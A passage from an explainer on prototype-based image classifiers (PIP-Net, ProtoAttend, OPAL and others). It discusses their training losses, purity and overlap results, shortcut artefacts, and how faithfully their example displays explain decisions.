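| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.18 | 1.71 |

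The loss is lowest when both versions of a patch clearly belong to the same prototype. The model could achieve this by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second term penalizes prototypes that don't appear in a batch of images. This stage doesn't use the class labels. A patch showing the sun and a patch showing a dog never form a pair, so this stage doesn't reward assigning them to the same prototype.

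After ten passes through the data, the model starts to learn the classes while continuing to train on the pairs. This stage also reduces the number of prototypes that matter. This is similar to a late penalty, since the prototypes take shape before the model has to use fewer of them.

The purity figures suggest that the method works, but they don't show that the paired views caused all of the improvement. With a ResNet encoder, PIP-Net reached a purity of 0.65, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Switching to a ConvNeXt encoder raised it to 0.93, a larger gain. The pairs alone were not enough either, since purity before the model learned the classes was 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. Nauta and colleagues did not train a version without the pairs, which would have isolated the pairs' effect.

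The method can only train the encoder to ignore what the alterations change. Both versions of a photograph usually show the same background, so a prototype for tree leaves, which Nauta and colleagues mention as a possibility, satisfies the loss as well as one for a beak. So does a prototype for compression artefacts that survive the alterations. A developer who suspects such artefacts can add random compression to the alterations, which is similar to the countermeasure Hoffmann and colleagues tested on ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues leave the use of PIP-Net against shortcuts to future work.

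### More pictures for each prototype

Nauta and colleagues illustrate each prototype with the ten patches that match it best. This doesn't affect the model's decision, but it gives the viewer more evidence about what the prototype responds to. A single picture might make the muddled prototype from the clip-art example look like a dog prototype, but a set of ten would include some suns.

They displayed prototypes from ProtoPNet and ProtoPool in the same way. In both models, some prototypes matched recognisable parts of the bird, while others were harder to interpret. Two of the ProtoPNet prototypes appeared to be duplicates, which would be hard to notice from one picture of each.

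The extra pictures make the explanation longer. PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt encoder uses about four prototypes for the predicted bird species, so ten pictures of each come to 40. A developer could show one picture at first and the other nine on request. No study has compared people who see one picture per prototype with people who see several. Ten pictures also don't help if they all share the same invisible artefact.

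ProtoAttend needs a different version of this remedy because it chooses prototypes separately for each input. A developer could show other photographs for which the model chose the same prototype as it did for the leopard. If these included several spotted cats in different settings, the coat pattern would be a more plausible reason for the match. If they all showed animals in tall grass, the developer could investigate whether the model might be matching the grass instead.

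### Neighbours that the decision did not use

A model could also decide from one prototype and display the candidates that ranked second to fifth. This would be easy for ProtoAttend, which already scores every candidate. Displaying the runners-up would not change the decision or the accuracy.

But those four photographs had zero weight, so removing them would not have changed the result. If the screen presents all five as reasons for the label, the explanation is no longer faithful. Viewers are unlikely to notice, since Arık and Pfister's raters also found random images of the predicted class helpful.

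The runners-up contain information about how the model measures similarity. If the top five candidates for a leopard are all photographs taken in tall grass, the viewer has a reason to doubt that the model relied on the coat pattern. If the second candidate is a jaguar, the viewer learns that the model rates the two animals as similar, even though only the leopard counted toward the prediction. The screen should therefore separate the example the model used from those it merely ranked highly, and show the weight of each. Researchers have not tested whether people understand or remember that distinction. COMiX doesn't need the distinction for the neighbours behind its votes, because each one has a vote.

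### Rewarding evidence from several parts

OPAL reverses the incentive in ProtoAttend's sparsity penalty by giving a class a higher score when its evidence is spread out. It reserves a fixed number of slots for each class, usually five. An image produces one number per slot, none of them negative, and the model scales the whole list to a length of 1. The similarity to class $c$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{c,j}$$

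where $m$ is the number of slots per class and $z_{c,j}$ is the number in slot $j$. Suppose that only the slots of the correct class respond. If one slot takes everything, the list is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the similarity is about 0.45. If all five respond equally, each holds about 0.45 and the similarity is 1. Training therefore favours five pieces of evidence over one.

Five slots could still all respond to the same patch and so show the same evidence five times. To prevent this, OPAL makes the slots compete at each place in the image, so that a strong response in one leaves less for the others. *OPAL* measures the overlap on a scale from 0, when every slot of a class peaks at a different place, to 100, when all of them peak at the same one. On pets, the overlap was 93.2 without the competition and 1.0 with it. Accuracy was slightly higher without it, at 93.2 per cent compared with 92.8, so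 measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that the explanations were redundant.

Spreading the slots out doesn't guarantee that each has a stable meaning. Only about half of OPAL's prototypes for birds reliably matched the same body part, about as many as in PIP-Net. LucidPPN, another recent model, reached 71.2 per cent, but it trains with outlines of body parts from a separate program. OPAL's loss also doesn't favour the bird over the branch it sits on if both help to identify the species.

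OPAL also loses part of what made example-based explanations attractive. Its prototypes are fixed positions in a list of numbers, and the model never compares the input with a training photograph. The display includes patches from other images of the predicted class to show what each position responds to, but those images have no more influence on the decision than ProtoAttend's runners-up.
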